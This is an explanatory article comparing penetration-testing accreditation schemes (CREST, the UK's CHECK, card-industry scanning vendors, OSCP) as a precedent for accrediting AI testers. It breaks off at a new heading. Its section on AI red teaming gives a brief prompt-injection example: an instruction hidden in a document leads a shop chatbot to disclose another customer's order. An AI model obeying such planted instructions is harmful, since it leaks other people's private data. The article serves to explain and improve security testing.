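# Penetration-testing accreditation as a precedent for certifying AI testers

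## What is a penetration test, and what can an accreditation scheme check?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find its weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says on its page *CHECK penetration testing* that testers use the same tools and techniques an adversary might. Companies and public bodies buy these tests from specialist firms, sometimes to find out how secure their systems are and often because a standard or a customer requires it.

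Most buyers cannot easily tell a good test from a poor one, so several bodies vouch for testers. CREST, an industry membership body, accredits firms. CHECK is a UK government scheme for firms that test public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure. The payment card industry's standards council approves companies, known as approved scanning vendors (ASVs), to run the external scans it requires. Individuals can sit exams such as the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP). In 2026 the first schemes began to accredit firms that test AI systems, and the older schemes are the obvious precedent.

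### From scoping to report

Suppose a housing association runs a website where tenants report repairs, and hires a firm to test it for a week. If the firm works to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), it begins with a scoping meeting. The association's managers say they worry most about someone reading tenants' personal details. Its technical staff describe the system, and the lead tester proposes the tests. The scope includes the website and its database but not the payment page, which another company hosts.

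The client and the testers also agree on how far the testers may go in exploiting a weakness and when the test is complete. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the payment card industry's security rules, recommends putting this in writing in *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), because otherwise a tester may go further than the client expected.

The testers first map the network, look for open ports (the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections) and list the site's pages and functions. An automated tool flags the web server's software as out of date. One tester then logs in with a tenant account that the association created for the test, opens a repair request, changes the request number in the address bar and sees another tenant's request. This flaw exposes one record at a time, but a member of staff has pasted a password into one of those records. The password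 opens the administration page, from which the testers can read the whole tenant database. They take only what the report needs as proof, delete the files they created, and remind the association to check that the clean-up is complete.

The report opens with a summary for managers, sets out the scope and any limits on it, and then lists each weakness with the machines affected, the likely impact and a fix. Under the NCSC standard, the tester rates each risk as high, medium, low or informational. The rating takes into account the CVSS score (a standard 0 to 10 rating of a vulnerability's severity), what an attack would mean for this client, and any other protections in place. The score alone is a poor guide because weaknesses can combine. In the example, neither the request number nor the stray password looks disastrous, but together they exposed the database. *The Simulated Security Assessment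 Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), based on interviews with 54 people in and around the UK industry, reports the same complaint about CVSS from providers.

### How a vulnerability scan differs

A vulnerability scan is a mostly or fully automated search for known weaknesses. A scan of the repairs website would have found the outdated software, but it would not have tried the password. It would probably also have missed the trick with the request number, because no catalogue of known flaws covers a site that only one association uses. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to picking the lock. According to the council's 2015 guidance, a scan takes seconds or minutes per machine, while a penetration test, which is mainly manual, may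 last days or weeks. The card industry's rules require scans at least every quarter and a penetration test at least once a year.

In practice, the distinction is less clear. Some providers told Knowles and colleagues that by default they do not exploit the weaknesses they find, and one said it judged "on the balance of probability" whether an attack would work. Clients and providers were both frustrated that there was no agreement on what a "penetration test" should include. One client said the reports were often "basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a widely used vulnerability scanner).

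### Why the buyer has trouble judging the work

If the association's report had listed only the outdated software, the site might have been well built, or the tester might have done nothing more than run a scanner. The association could not tell which, because it does not know how many weaknesses the site had. Matt Strahan (2020), writing on the blog of the testing firm Volkis, imagines two testers who each report five vulnerabilities. One of them has missed 20 more, but the client is equally pleased with both. Economists call this a hidden action problem because the tester knows how much effort went into the job and the client does not.

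Clients also have trouble judging testing firms before they sign a contract. Haroon Meer, in *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today* (2012), a talk posted by his company Thinkst, compared the trade to the "market for lemons". Buyers of used cars who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, owners of good cars stop selling at that price, and bad cars take over the market. By the same logic, a careful testing firm cannot charge more for its care. Meer gave no data, but the interviews by Knowles and colleagues are consistent with his argument. Clients often could not tell providers apart, even among some with CREST or CHECK status, and providers complained that clients chose mainly on price. One client said "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Buyers of other security services report similar trouble. In a survey of 5,000 organisations by the security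 company Sophos, *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, 79% found it hard to assess the trustworthiness of new vendors, and 62% had trouble even with vendors they already used.

The two difficulties need different remedies. Vetting firms before they enter the market helps a buyer choose one, but it does much less to ensure that the firm puts enough effort into a particular job. Someone has to examine the job itself to check that.

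Satisfied customers are weak evidence too. The clients whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed described reports as anything from "very impressed" to "atrocious", and smaller clients tended to be happier. Larger clients usually have more technical staff, so perhaps they were better able to see what was wrong, though they may also have had more reports to compare. In *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, an experimenter hired testers with overwhelmingly positive reviews on an online marketplace to examine a web form. One of them, who charged $20 and claimed an ethical-hacking certificate, missed every high-severity flaw. The serious problem in that tester's report was a decoy login that the experimenter had set up to watch intruders. A $20 job is little evidence about professional firms, but it suggests that good reviews from ordinary clients are a poor guide to a tester's skill.

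Even a skilled and honest tester leaves some doubt about whether a system is secure. The software-security specialist Gary McGraw wrote of a "badness-ometer" in the 2006 Dr. Dobb's article *Beyond the Badness-ometer*. *Buying Security*, a guide from the newsletter tl;dr sec, describes it as a dial that runs from terrible security to "we don't know", with no reading for "secure". Meer makes the point about routes of attack. One tester may get in through a previously unknown software flaw, another through a reused password and a third through a deceptive email. Each writes a valid report but misses the other ways in. The buyer would most like to know the test's coverage, meaning the share of the system's relevant flaws, or of the agreed risks, that the test examined or found, but the report cannot provide that figure for unknown flaws.

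### Accreditation, certification and licence

In penetration testing, accreditation is a body's formal recognition that a firm is competent to offer a testing service. Certification is a credential that an individual earns, usually by passing an exam. CREST, which has more than 500 accredited member companies, uses the two words this way. A licence is legal permission that a provider must have to sell the service. Unlike a doctor who loses a licence, a testing firm that loses a voluntary accreditation can keep working, perhaps with fewer customers.

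International standards bodies use "accreditation" more narrowly. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of ISO and IEC, defines certification as an independent party's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. It reserves "accreditation" for bodies that do the testing, inspecting or certifying, and accreditation must cover their impartiality and consistent operation as well as their competence. For example, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, explains in *Accreditation vs Certification* (2020) that accreditation to the standard ISO/IEC 17025 gives assurance that a laboratory is competent to carry out specified tests. Since 1 January 2026, the international authority for this system has been a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation.

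A penetration-testing firm could in principle seek this kind of accreditation as a testing laboratory. CREST membership is different, but CREST's use of the word "accreditation" is not plainly wrong, because ISO/IEC accept that an accreditation body may get its authority from the market as well as from government. Buyers should ask which kind a firm holds, and should know that under the ISO/IEC definition a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

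### AI red teaming

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail, leak or behave harmfully. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a document, ask a shop's chatbot to summarise the document, and see whether the chatbot obeys the instruction and discloses another customer's order. The phrase comes from conventional security, where a red team exercise is a long penetration test with wider permissions, such as permission to deceive staff or enter a building. An AI tester is a firm or person who tests AI systems for others, whether for security, safety or reliability, and their methods may include red teaming. Buyers of these tests have the same problem as buyers of penetration tests, because a chatbot that passes may be robust, or the tester may not have tried very hard.

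### Four things an assessor can examine

The easiest thing to inspect is the firm's **processes**. The assessor reads its written testing method, which CREST and CHECK both reviewed before admitting a firm, along with its quality controls, rules for handling client data and complaints procedure. These documents matter because a testing firm holds a list of its clients' weaknesses, but an assessor cannot tell from them whether the testers follow the written method on a given job. When Knowles and colleagues talked to 32 providers about their methods, none followed any single published one, and the answers included "Whatever's available" and "A combination of everybody's". The researchers did not conclude that the work was poor, and providers said they needed the freedom to adapt to each client.

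The assessor checks the **credentials of the firm's people** through certificates, professional titles, security clearances and records of experience. The PCI Security Standards Council treats certifications as a possible sign of skill but warns that they are not enough on their own. It suggests asking how long the tester has worked, on what size of organisation and with which technologies. Experience with the technologies matters most, because a general certificate cannot show that its holder understands the system being tested. In its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the NCSC tells buyers that it has not assessed any CHECK company's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as those that run industrial equipment. In *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers*, Turner reports the agency's warning that testers without industrial experience could overlook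 vulnerabilities or disturb the machinery.

To assess **skill on a test task**, an examiner can build a system with planted flaws, which are weaknesses put there deliberately for the tester to find. The examiner then knows the total number of flaws, which the housing association did not. A candidate who finds seven of ten planted flaws has a coverage of 70%. This result does not measure how well the candidate will later do on a client's system, with flaws that no examiner chose and a deadline that the client set. Predictive validity is how well a credential predicts the quality of the holder's later work. Measuring it requires following candidates into their jobs and comparing their work there with their test results.

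The last thing an assessor can check is the **work delivered to clients**, by reading real reports, as the NCSC does when it samples CHECK companies' work at random through the year. A knowledgeable reader can spot a confused explanation, an unexplained severity rating, or pages of raw scanner output. The CHECK standard allows automated tools but treats heavy reliance on them, without enough interpretation, as a failure. However, an assessor cannot tell from a report which flaws the tester missed. The two five-item reports in Strahan's story would look the same to an auditor as they did to the client, unless the auditor paid for someone to test the system again.

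A test task uses an artificial system with a known number of flaws, while delivered work comes from real systems with an unknown number. The schemes differ in which kind of evidence they mainly rely on. A dash in the table means only that the scheme does not rely mainly on that kind of evidence. The entries for ASVs and the OSCP, and CREST's entries on staff and reports, follow the 2016 account by Knowles and colleagues.

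| Scheme | Firm's processes | Credentials of its people | Skill on a test task | Work delivered to clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST (firms) | Policies and procedures | Staff vetting and training | – | Reports not audited in 2016 |
| CHECK | Testing method and quality control | Professional titles and clearance | – | Random samples |
| Approved scanning vendors | – | – | Trial on the council's own systems | – |
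| OSCP (individuals) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Exam in a virtual lab | – |

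## What does CREST check before it accredits a company?

CREST started in the UK in 2006, according to its *Our Vision*, though Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* puts the founding in late 2008. Its name once stood for the Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers. In the Computer Weekly interview, its then president, Ian Glover, said the market before CREST had been "a bit like the Wild West". Buyers had trouble judging testers and could do little if the work went wrong. Glover also thought there was a high chance that an unconstrained tester would accidentally bring down a client's system. CREST responded by vetting firms, certifying individuals and holding both to codes of conduct. It had just under 200 member companies at the time of the interview and now has more than twice as many.

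### Who runs CREST and who pays for it

Member firms elect a council in each region, such as Asia or the UK. The chairs of those councils sit on an International Council with the chairs of specialist groups and CREST's senior staff. CREST's *International Vision Regional Focus* names the International Council's chair as Rodrigo Marcos Alvarez, who runs the penetration-testing consultancy SECFORCE. Several other members of the International Council run or work for security firms. Under CREST's *Business Terms and Conditions* (2025), each accredited firm also becomes a member of CREST under company law and can vote at general meetings.

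The firms that CREST assesses choose many of the people who oversee it. These firms know the trade, and an accredited firm has a reason to keep weak competitors from being accredited. It also has a reason to oppose any requirement that it might fail itself. Outsiders may hear little about disputes over CREST's requirements, because its *Code of Conduct* (2024) bars firms from publishing anything "derogatory to CREST".

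CREST is a not-for-profit body, but it charges the firms it assesses. An application costs £1,200, and CREST quotes the joining and annual fees on request. Members get a 30% discount on some CREST exams. According to CREST's *About Membership*, they also get a listing on an online marketplace that helps generate sales leads. Because firms that pass pay further fees, CREST has a commercial reason to admit more of them, although accreditation would be worth little if every firm had it.

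### What the applicant submits

An applicant signs a mutual non-disclosure agreement with CREST and gets access to an online portal, where it fills in a form about the company and provides evidence that it meets the requirements. It also fills in a separate form for each service, which CREST uses to review how the company delivers that service. The applicant submits its procedure for client complaints and registers the employees who will do the work. CREST's own accreditation team audits members. Glover described a paper audit, an on-site audit and, "where appropriate", a technical assessment.

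CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* lists a general standard for all companies and a separate one for each service, which CREST emails to people who fill in a request form. The penetration-testing standard has six parts, according to Security Boulevard's *Introducing the New CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (2025). One covers preparation, including contracts, confidentiality, information security and the briefing before a test. Another covers scoping and requires the firm to write down the client's requirements, keep to them and set up clear channels of communication. In July 2026 CREST added requirements on the use of AI, which are optional according to Poireault's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026).

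The guide *CREST Defensible Penetration Test* (CREST, 2023) lists what CREST reviews when a penetration-testing firm applies for accreditation. The table sorts the items by whether they concern the firm's processes or its people.

| Area | What CREST reviews | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Structure, ownership, insurance, contract management, quality measurement | Process |
| Its staff | Personnel management, background checks | People |
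| Information security | ISO 27001 (a standard for managing information security), data handling and retention | Process |
| Testing | Method, risk management, handling of exceptions, communication | Process |
| Running a job | Oversight, quality control, points of escalation | Process |

Most of these items concern process. The list doesn't include reports the firm has delivered to clients or a trial on a system with planted flaws. Yet in the same guide CREST said that every accredited penetration-testing firm had shown its process to be "robust, repeatable and capable of identifying and exploiting security vulnerabilities". An assessor can judge from documents whether a process is repeatable, but would need to see results to know whether it finds vulnerabilities.

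CREST reviews the firm's own testing method instead of prescribing a single one, and the firm then promises to follow it. CREST's reason is that one client may want a mobile phone tested and another an aircraft carrier, and detailed instructions for both would be extremely complex. Clients can hold the firm to its promise, but CREST accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of what firms claim in their applications, and it "does not underwrite the result" of their work.

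### Renewal, complaints and removal

Accredited firms renew every year and, under the 2025 terms, go through a full re-assessment every three years. Between assessments, they must tell CREST at once about any change that could invalidate their accreditation. They must also tell it within 30 days if a consultant leaves, which matters most for a small firm that could lose much of its expertise with one person.

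Suppose an intruder breaks into the housing association's website through a flaw that its accredited testing firm missed. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), the association should first try to settle the matter with the firm. It can then complain to CREST if the tender or contract mentioned CREST. CREST's head of governance and legal affairs investigates, and the chief executive oversees the investigation. Both the association and the firm must agree to the procedure.

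The investigator compares the firm's conduct with the code and the promises in its application, and may ask for evidence or interview staff. CREST sends its initial view to the firm, considers the firm's reply, and agrees on corrective actions with deadlines. It can also bring in outside experts all parties accept. CREST expects to deal with the substance of most complaints within eight weeks, but it is unlikely to reach a final decision while a related court case is under way.

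If CREST finds a breach of the code, it can suspend or remove the firm, bar it from reapplying, bar its staff from CREST exams and reclaim the cost of the investigation. A firm facing suspension or removal can appeal to the International Council. The managers who made the original decision do not take part in the appeal, but some of the people who decide it may work for the firm's competitors.

A complaint lets CREST look closely at a particular job, but the process has two weaknesses as a check on quality. The first is that it relies on clients to notice poor work, and a client usually learns about a missed flaw only when someone else finds it. Even then, a tester who missed the flaw while following the agreed method may not have broken any rule. The second weakness is confidentiality. CREST may tell outsiders when it suspends or removes a firm, and it takes the firm off its website, but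 it keeps the details of lesser cases private. A buyer comparing two accredited firms therefore cannot find out from CREST how many complaints each has had.

### The Pathway for firms that are not ready

Firms that cannot yet meet the full requirements can start at one of two earlier stages, Pathway and Pathway+. CREST publicised them in July 2025 (*CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), though its code had mentioned them a year earlier.

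A Pathway firm registers its details, signs the code of conduct and pays £250 a year. It has two years to reach Pathway+, which costs £1,500 a year. At that stage, it rates itself against the company standard and at least one service standard, comments on each objective, confirms that it has evidence and attests that its answers are accurate. CREST's *The Accreditation Pathway* states that CREST does not independently review the results. The firm then has another two years to gain full accreditation, although CREST may extend the deadline or move the firm back to Pathway.

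The Pathway and Pathway+ stages each come with a logo and a listing on CREST's website, which a hurried buyer could mistake for accreditation. CREST therefore requires a clearly visible statement on the firm's own site that it "is not" an accredited member. A firm that misuses the branding loses its status at once and may have to wait up to five years to reapply. CREST's complaints process does not cover firms at either stage, so an unhappy client has to deal with the firm directly. The client can only send CREST feedback, which CREST considers when it reviews the firm's progress.

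In some countries, outside funding pays for firms to enter Pathway and Pathway+, the stages that prepare them for accreditation. The funded programme, CREST CAMP, matches eligible firms with accredited ones for at least four days of mentoring on policies, methods and working practices. CREST reports that firms which complete Pathway or Pathway+ succeed more often when they apply for accreditation. It gives no figures, and the difference may arise because better-organised firms are more likely to prepare.

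### The exams for individual testers

CREST also certifies individuals at three levels. The table shows roughly how much experience after a good degree Glover associated with each level, and what work he said people certified at that level could do.

| Level | Penetration-testing exam | Experience | Role on a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Practitioner Security Analyst (CPSA) | 2,500 hours | Works with support |
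| Registered | Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) | 6,000 hours | Works without support but cannot sign off |
| Certified | Certified Tester (CCT), in infrastructure or web applications | 10,000 hours | Can sign off |

At 40 hours a week and 46 weeks a year, 10,000 hours is nearly five and a half years of full-time work.

CREST describes its exams as timed, with written and lab-based work. The CRT and both versions of the CCT appear on its 2023 list of qualifications for people who carry out tests. CREST says it leaves exams without a practical lab off the list because they are worse at measuring testing skill. The CPSA is not on the list, which fits the practitioner's supporting role. CREST later added the CRSA, another practical exam at the registered level. According to Mission Critical Magazine's *Crest launches new globally available practical penetration testing certification*, the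 CRSA had a larger web-application component than the CRT, and candidates could sit it at selected commercial test centres worldwide.

Member firms have been involved in the exams as well as the councils. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2023) defined an exam assessor as someone CREST engaged from a member company. The 2025 complaints process no longer specifies where assessors come from. Practising testers are well placed to judge other testers, but an assessor from a member firm could have colleagues or competitors among the candidates.

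CREST considers each person's skills, experience and any qualifications they hold, and looks for a team with enough suitable people. A firm does not need any CREST-certified testers to become accredited. CREST says that a pass in its CRT or CCT exams, which can count towards a role in the government's CHECK scheme, "merely demonstrates technical competence".

### The firm's badge and the people on the job

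Suppose an accredited firm employs 20 testers. Two senior testers, who both hold the CCT, wrote the method that CREST reviewed, but the firm gives the housing association's test to someone who joined last month.

Under the 2024 code, the firm decides whether this newcomer is qualified for the job, and CREST does not approve the team. The firm must have a suitably qualified consultant lead each task, must not make misleading claims about its staff's expertise, and must give the client details of the qualifications of everyone who scopes, carries out or signs off the test. The association can therefore find out who will work on its test and ask for somebody else.

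These duties apply when the firm does the job as a "CREST assignment". An accredited firm may also work outside CREST's rules if it says so clearly in the tender or contract. A buyer who chose the firm for its CREST logo might miss that statement, so it is worth insisting on a CREST assignment in writing.

CREST has changed its position on whether accreditation should cover the competence of a firm's consultants. In 2023, an "accredited" firm had passed an audit of its processes, and an "approved" firm had also shown that it had competent consultants. The 2024 code included both requirements in its definition of "accredited", but the 2025 terms define the word without mentioning consultants.

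Applicants must register everyone involved in delivering an accredited service, a rule Meaker (2022) introduced in *The evolution of the CREST Accreditation process*. At first, a person needed only to provide identifying details and sign the code to receive a CREST ID, and information about skills and exams was optional. In its current application route, CREST describes registration as a way to show that staff are competent and qualified, so it may now ask for more.

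CREST has also acknowledged that its members vary. In *Registering your skilled professionals*, it said that its single accreditation standard "needs to evolve" and that it had begun moving towards a tiered one. Its three current membership tiers mainly reflect a firm's size and the number of services it sells, and do not rank firms by their testers' skill.

CREST addresses this problem most fully in its 2023 guide, which describes a "defensible penetration test". A buyer who asks for one should get an accredited firm and named people with CREST IDs for scoping, testing and sign-off. The firm's report must list these people's qualifications and show that they meet CREST's regional lists, which include certificates from other bodies, such as the OSCP. This gives the firm less say over who counts as qualified. However, a company officer may sign off the test instead of a qualified tester.

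The report must also include a timeline of the main activities, and the client can ask for the logs. This is probably the most useful part for a client who suspects that the tester did little more than run a scanner. The client could learn from the logs, for example, that the tester never tried to log in to the tenants' accounts or spent only an hour on the database.

CREST left the client and the firm to agree on the scope and what to test. By "defensible" it meant that the way a firm conducted the test should stand up to legal challenge, which is a different aim from finding as many flaws as possible. CREST conceded that clients and testers could still expect different things and that "market failure" could continue, so it drew up a more detailed programme for web and mobile applications, based on the security standards of OWASP, a software security non-profit.

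## What does the UK government's CHECK scheme require of testers and their reports?

Firms in the NCSC's CHECK scheme must send it their reports on all but the most highly classified systems. The NCSC therefore does not have to wait for a client to complain about a poor penetration test, which is usually the only way CREST learns of one. The NCSC also sets the method that CHECK firms follow, whereas CREST reviews a method that each firm has written for itself.

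### How CHECK began and who has to use it

CHECK began in the 1990s under CESG, the information-security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. CESG's work later passed to the NCSC, also part of GCHQ. Private firms were already selling penetration tests, which the government still calls "IT health checks". An older set of rules, the NCSC's *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines*, states that the scheme aimed to make those services suitable for government. To lead a test, a person had to pass a practical exam called an assault course, which covered Unix, Windows NT, network protocols, testing tools and firewalls. A firm could take CHECK work only while it employed at least one person who had passed.

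CESG had no power to make departments use the scheme. The practitioner's handbook *Unauthorised Access* says in its entry *Communication–Electronics Security Group CHECK* that departments in practice hired whoever they liked, and that the hardest part of getting CHECK status was paying the fee.

Departments still get their instructions mainly through guidance. The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC)*, updated in February 2022, says central government bodies should choose a CHECK firm, while other public bodies may use CREST or two smaller schemes, the Tiger Scheme and the Cyber Scheme. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, in the government's service manual, also accepts testers with accreditation equivalent to CHECK's. *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, from the housing ministry (MHCLG), says the ministry buys its external tests through CHECK, but its own security team may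 do the work instead.

*A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) says that CHECK is compulsory for any system that handles information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest government classification, or above. The government's own guidance is less strict, and Lewis Cradduck's firm, Pen Test Partners, sells CHECK tests. Outside government the scheme is optional, so the housing association in the earlier example could hire a CHECK firm but probably would not have to.

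The NCSC (2026) has since added a separate scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation, for critical organisations that want to test their resilience against realistic attacks. *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the launch on 12 November.

### What a firm needs to join

The NCSC opens applications only when it needs to, and a firm that it invites has four weeks to apply. The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* lists what the firm must have:

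- at least one qualified team leader
- two recent penetration-test reports written by someone it proposes as a team leader
- a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which covers basic security controls, for all systems that hold client data.

CHECK membership is free, although firms pay for the certificate and for their testers' qualifications. The NCSC, unlike CREST, therefore has no fee income to lose by rejecting a firm. A firm may be missing from the CHECK list only because applications were closed, so its absence is weak evidence about its quality.

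The NCSC checks the firm's credit rating and whether the firm or its officers have convictions for offences such as fraud. In its buyer's guide, the NCSC warns that the results apply only at the time of the checks, and that membership does not guarantee that using the firm carries no security risk.

Under the NCSC's standard, version 1.1 of which dates from November 2024, each firm must name people who are accountable for three parts of the work:

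- The **service owner** is accountable for the service as a whole. This person sends the NCSC an annual report, keeps the firm's records up to date and collects feedback from clients.
- The **technical lead** is accountable for the quality of the tests and reports, and for training. The NCSC expects this person to be an experienced penetration tester but does not insist on it.
- The **team leader** is accountable for an individual test. The firm names a primary team leader for each job, who is responsible for the team's behaviour and advice and signs off the report.

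The client and the testers must be able to contact the primary team leader throughout the test. Under the older rules, a team leader had to be on site the whole time.

Only testers registered by the NCSC may work on a CHECK test. A CREST-accredited firm could decide that someone who joined last month was ready for the housing association's job, but a CHECK firm would first have to register the newcomer. Everyone on the team also needs at least SC clearance, a level of government security vetting. Clearance is evidence that a tester can be trusted with sensitive systems, not that they are skilled. The NCSC does not sponsor every clearance, and it leaves buyers to confirm that they are valid.

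### From approved exams to professional titles

For most of CHECK's history, testers qualified by passing an approved exam. In November 2024 the NCSC replaced this requirement with one to hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. The government has also committed to using the Council's titles in its security career framework.

| Role | Minimum title | Technical exam | Deadline for existing testers |
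|---|---|---|---|
| Team member | Practitioner | CREST's CRT or The Cyber Scheme's CSTM | 31 March 2026 |
| Team leader | Principal | CREST's CCT or The Cyber Scheme's CSTL | 31 March 2025 |

Testers who missed their deadline were ineligible for CHECK work until they obtained the title, and new team members need it before they apply. The higher Chartered title also qualifies its holder to lead a team. As a rough guide, The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* matches the Principal title to leaders with less than three years' experience and the Chartered title to those with more than five.

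An application has five parts. Part A is the technical exam, which applicants with a valid pass do not need to resit. Parts B to E cover non-technical skills. Applicants describe evidence from their own work, and then either another professional interviews them or an independent person vouches for them in writing. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Contextualisation Security Testing v2* (2023), produced with help from CREST and The Cyber Scheme, gives examples of suitable evidence.

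CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* confirms that the existing exams cover most of the technical requirements. A buyer can therefore learn more about a tester's professional conduct from the new titles than from the exams alone, but little more about whether the tester can find flaws.

Testers who hold the title must still renew their technical exam certificate every three years, according to the UK Cyber Security Council's June 2025 letter, *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements*. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025), published that November, interprets the rule less strictly. It says that a certificate that was valid when the tester applied for the title counts for the next three years, even if it expires in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the Council's letter,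 which requires testers to hold the title and a valid certificate "concurrently". CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* repeats the stricter rule.

Retaking an exam tests current skill better if the examiners keep the exam up to date. *Unauthorised Access* told readers not to expect the old assault course to change much between attempts.

A primary team leader must also have qualified in the discipline of the test, either infrastructure or web applications. Someone who has passed only the infrastructure exam could not be the primary leader for a test of the housing association's website.

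Title holders must also complete 75 hours of professional development over three years, or about half an hour a week. In June 2025 the Council was still working out the detailed rules. Hours of training are easy to count but are a weak sign of what a tester has learned.

### What CHECK testers must test for

The central rule of the NCSC's testing method is that a firm "must test for all obvious potential vulnerabilities within the agreed scope". The NCSC illustrates this with two lists of minimum activities, one for infrastructure and one for web applications.

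For infrastructure, testers must:

1. map the network
2. scan for open ports
3. identify the services that are running
4. look for vulnerabilities
5. exploit them
6. do what a real attacker would do after getting in, such as gaining more privileges or moving to other machines.

When testing a website, testers must list where the application accepts requests and check for the ten major risks published by OWASP. They must also try the site as different kinds of user and look for two common attacks, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In the first, an attacker gets a page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the second, the attacker tricks the browser into sending a request the visitor did not intend. The NCSC acknowledges in footnotes that it based its definitions of many of the listed activities on the output of a language model from the AI company Perplexity.

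Exploitation is on both lists. By contrast, Knowles and colleagues heard in 2016 that some providers did not exploit weaknesses by default. CHECK testers must still take reasonable care to avoid damage. If a client considers part of a system too critical to attack, the firm must assess it another way, for example by comparing its software version with lists of known flaws.

The NCSC does not define "obvious". On the housing association's website, a CHECK tester would have to log in with different user accounts and would then be well placed to notice that changing a request number opens another tenant's request. A password in one of those requests is less clearly an obvious vulnerability. The NCSC could more easily fault a firm that never tried a tenant's account than one that tried an account and overlooked the password.

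The NCSC also has rules for what a firm must do when a client asks for the wrong test. If the association wants its website tested a week before it replaces the software, the firm must explain why the results would be of little use and propose an alternative. If the association insists, the firm must record both the advice and the decision in its report, so that later readers know how much weight to give the results.

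On large networks, testers may examine a sample of the machines. The NCSC's standard sets no minimum size, but requires the sample to suit the system and the importance of its parts. The government's IT health check guidance sets the minimum at 10% of the organisation's devices, so one with 5,000 devices could have as few as 500 scanned, although many of the 5,000 may have the same configuration.

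### What the report must contain

Only a team leader who worked on the test may write the report. The leader must list the weaknesses, explain how the tests met the agreed scope, and state the highest level of impact the testers achieved. The leader must also explain any sampling, any changes to the scope during the test, and any restrictions the client imposed.

Wherever possible, testers must confirm that each vulnerability exists. They group vulnerabilities by type and must give a reason for lowering any severity rating. Their recommended fixes must suit the client's circumstances and not favour a particular vendor. If a full fix would take too long, the report must offer an alternative. The report must not contain passwords or personal details, so the housing association's report would describe the stray password without printing it. The NCSC also specifies some vocabulary, such as "allow/deny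 list" instead of "white/black list".

The NCSC has a rule against relying heavily on automated tools because clients depend on the firm to explain what the results mean for them. If a scanner flags the association's web server as out of date, the tester should explain whether an attacker could use the flaw, what it would expose and how urgently the association should fix it. The rule appears only in the list for infrastructure tests, but testers must confirm vulnerabilities and describe their impact in every CHECK report.

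### The NCSC's right to read reports

CHECK's most distinctive requirement is that the firm's contract with its client must give the firm the right to send the NCSC a copy of the report. The firm uploads reports on systems below SECRET to a secure portal. For systems classified SECRET or above, the client keeps the report and must show it to the NCSC on request.

CHECK firms have told the NCSC that some clients are uncomfortable with this arrangement. Their concern is understandable, because a collection of reports on weaknesses across the public sector would be valuable to an attacker. The NCSC allows only authorised people to see the reports, which they use to check the firms' work and look for trends in the country's vulnerabilities. It anonymises this research and promises not to name and shame organisations.

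The NCSC chooses the reports it checks. Knowles and colleagues found that in 2016 CESG also reviewed reports and held an annual audit, for which each firm sent the two reports that best showed its technical ability. A firm's two best reports may not represent the work an ordinary client receives, so a random sample is a fairer test.

The older guidelines also let officials attend selected tests, where they could see what a tester tried and skipped. The 2024 standard covers sending reports to the NCSC but does not mention visits, although firms also sign a separate agreement with the NCSC that may allow them.

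An NCSC official can spot signs of careless work in a report on the housing association's website without accessing the website. The report might hardly mention the database even though it is in scope, show no sign that anyone logged in as a tenant, or recommend fixes using generic text from a scanner.

The official still could not tell from the report whether the testers had missed the stray password. The timeline and logs in CREST's "defensible penetration test" would give some idea of how hard they looked, but the CHECK standard does not require either. The client may also have kept the weakest systems out of the test. Several CHECK clients told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately narrowed the scope to reduce the risk of bad findings. An official may be able to see that a scope was narrow, but cannot see what the testers would have found outside it.

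With so many reports, the NCSC could in principle compare firms in ways that no single client can. If one firm rarely found access-control flaws on council websites while others often found them on similar sites, the NCSC would have reason to look more closely at that firm's work. The firm's clients might simply have better websites, so the NCSC would need to have some of those sites retested to find out. The uses it describes for the reports do not include such comparisons.

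The NCSC keeps the results of its reviews confidential between itself and each firm, and none appear to have been published. The closest available evidence is a second-hand account from Cradduck, who wrote in November 2025 that the reviews had found too many reports were still "tool output dumps". Nearly a decade earlier, one client had made a similar complaint to Knowles and colleagues, saying that the CHECK reports it received contained "no interpretation of results" and rarely explained root causes.

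Cradduck added that the NCSC had increased the number and frequency of its reviews, and that a primary team leader could lose CHECK status over a substandard report. This gives team leaders a strong reason to write better reports. But without published figures, buyers cannot tell how common poor reports are, whether the extra reviews have made them less common, or which firms wrote them.

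## How are payment card scanning vendors tested, and how good were their scans?

CREST and the NCSC judge firms mainly by their documents, their people and, in the NCSC's case, their reports. The PCI Security Standards Council also gives scanning vendors a practical test. Each vendor must scan a network with planted flaws, and repeat the test every year. A university team ran a similar test while posing as an ordinary customer, and published the results in 2019.

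### The quarterly scan

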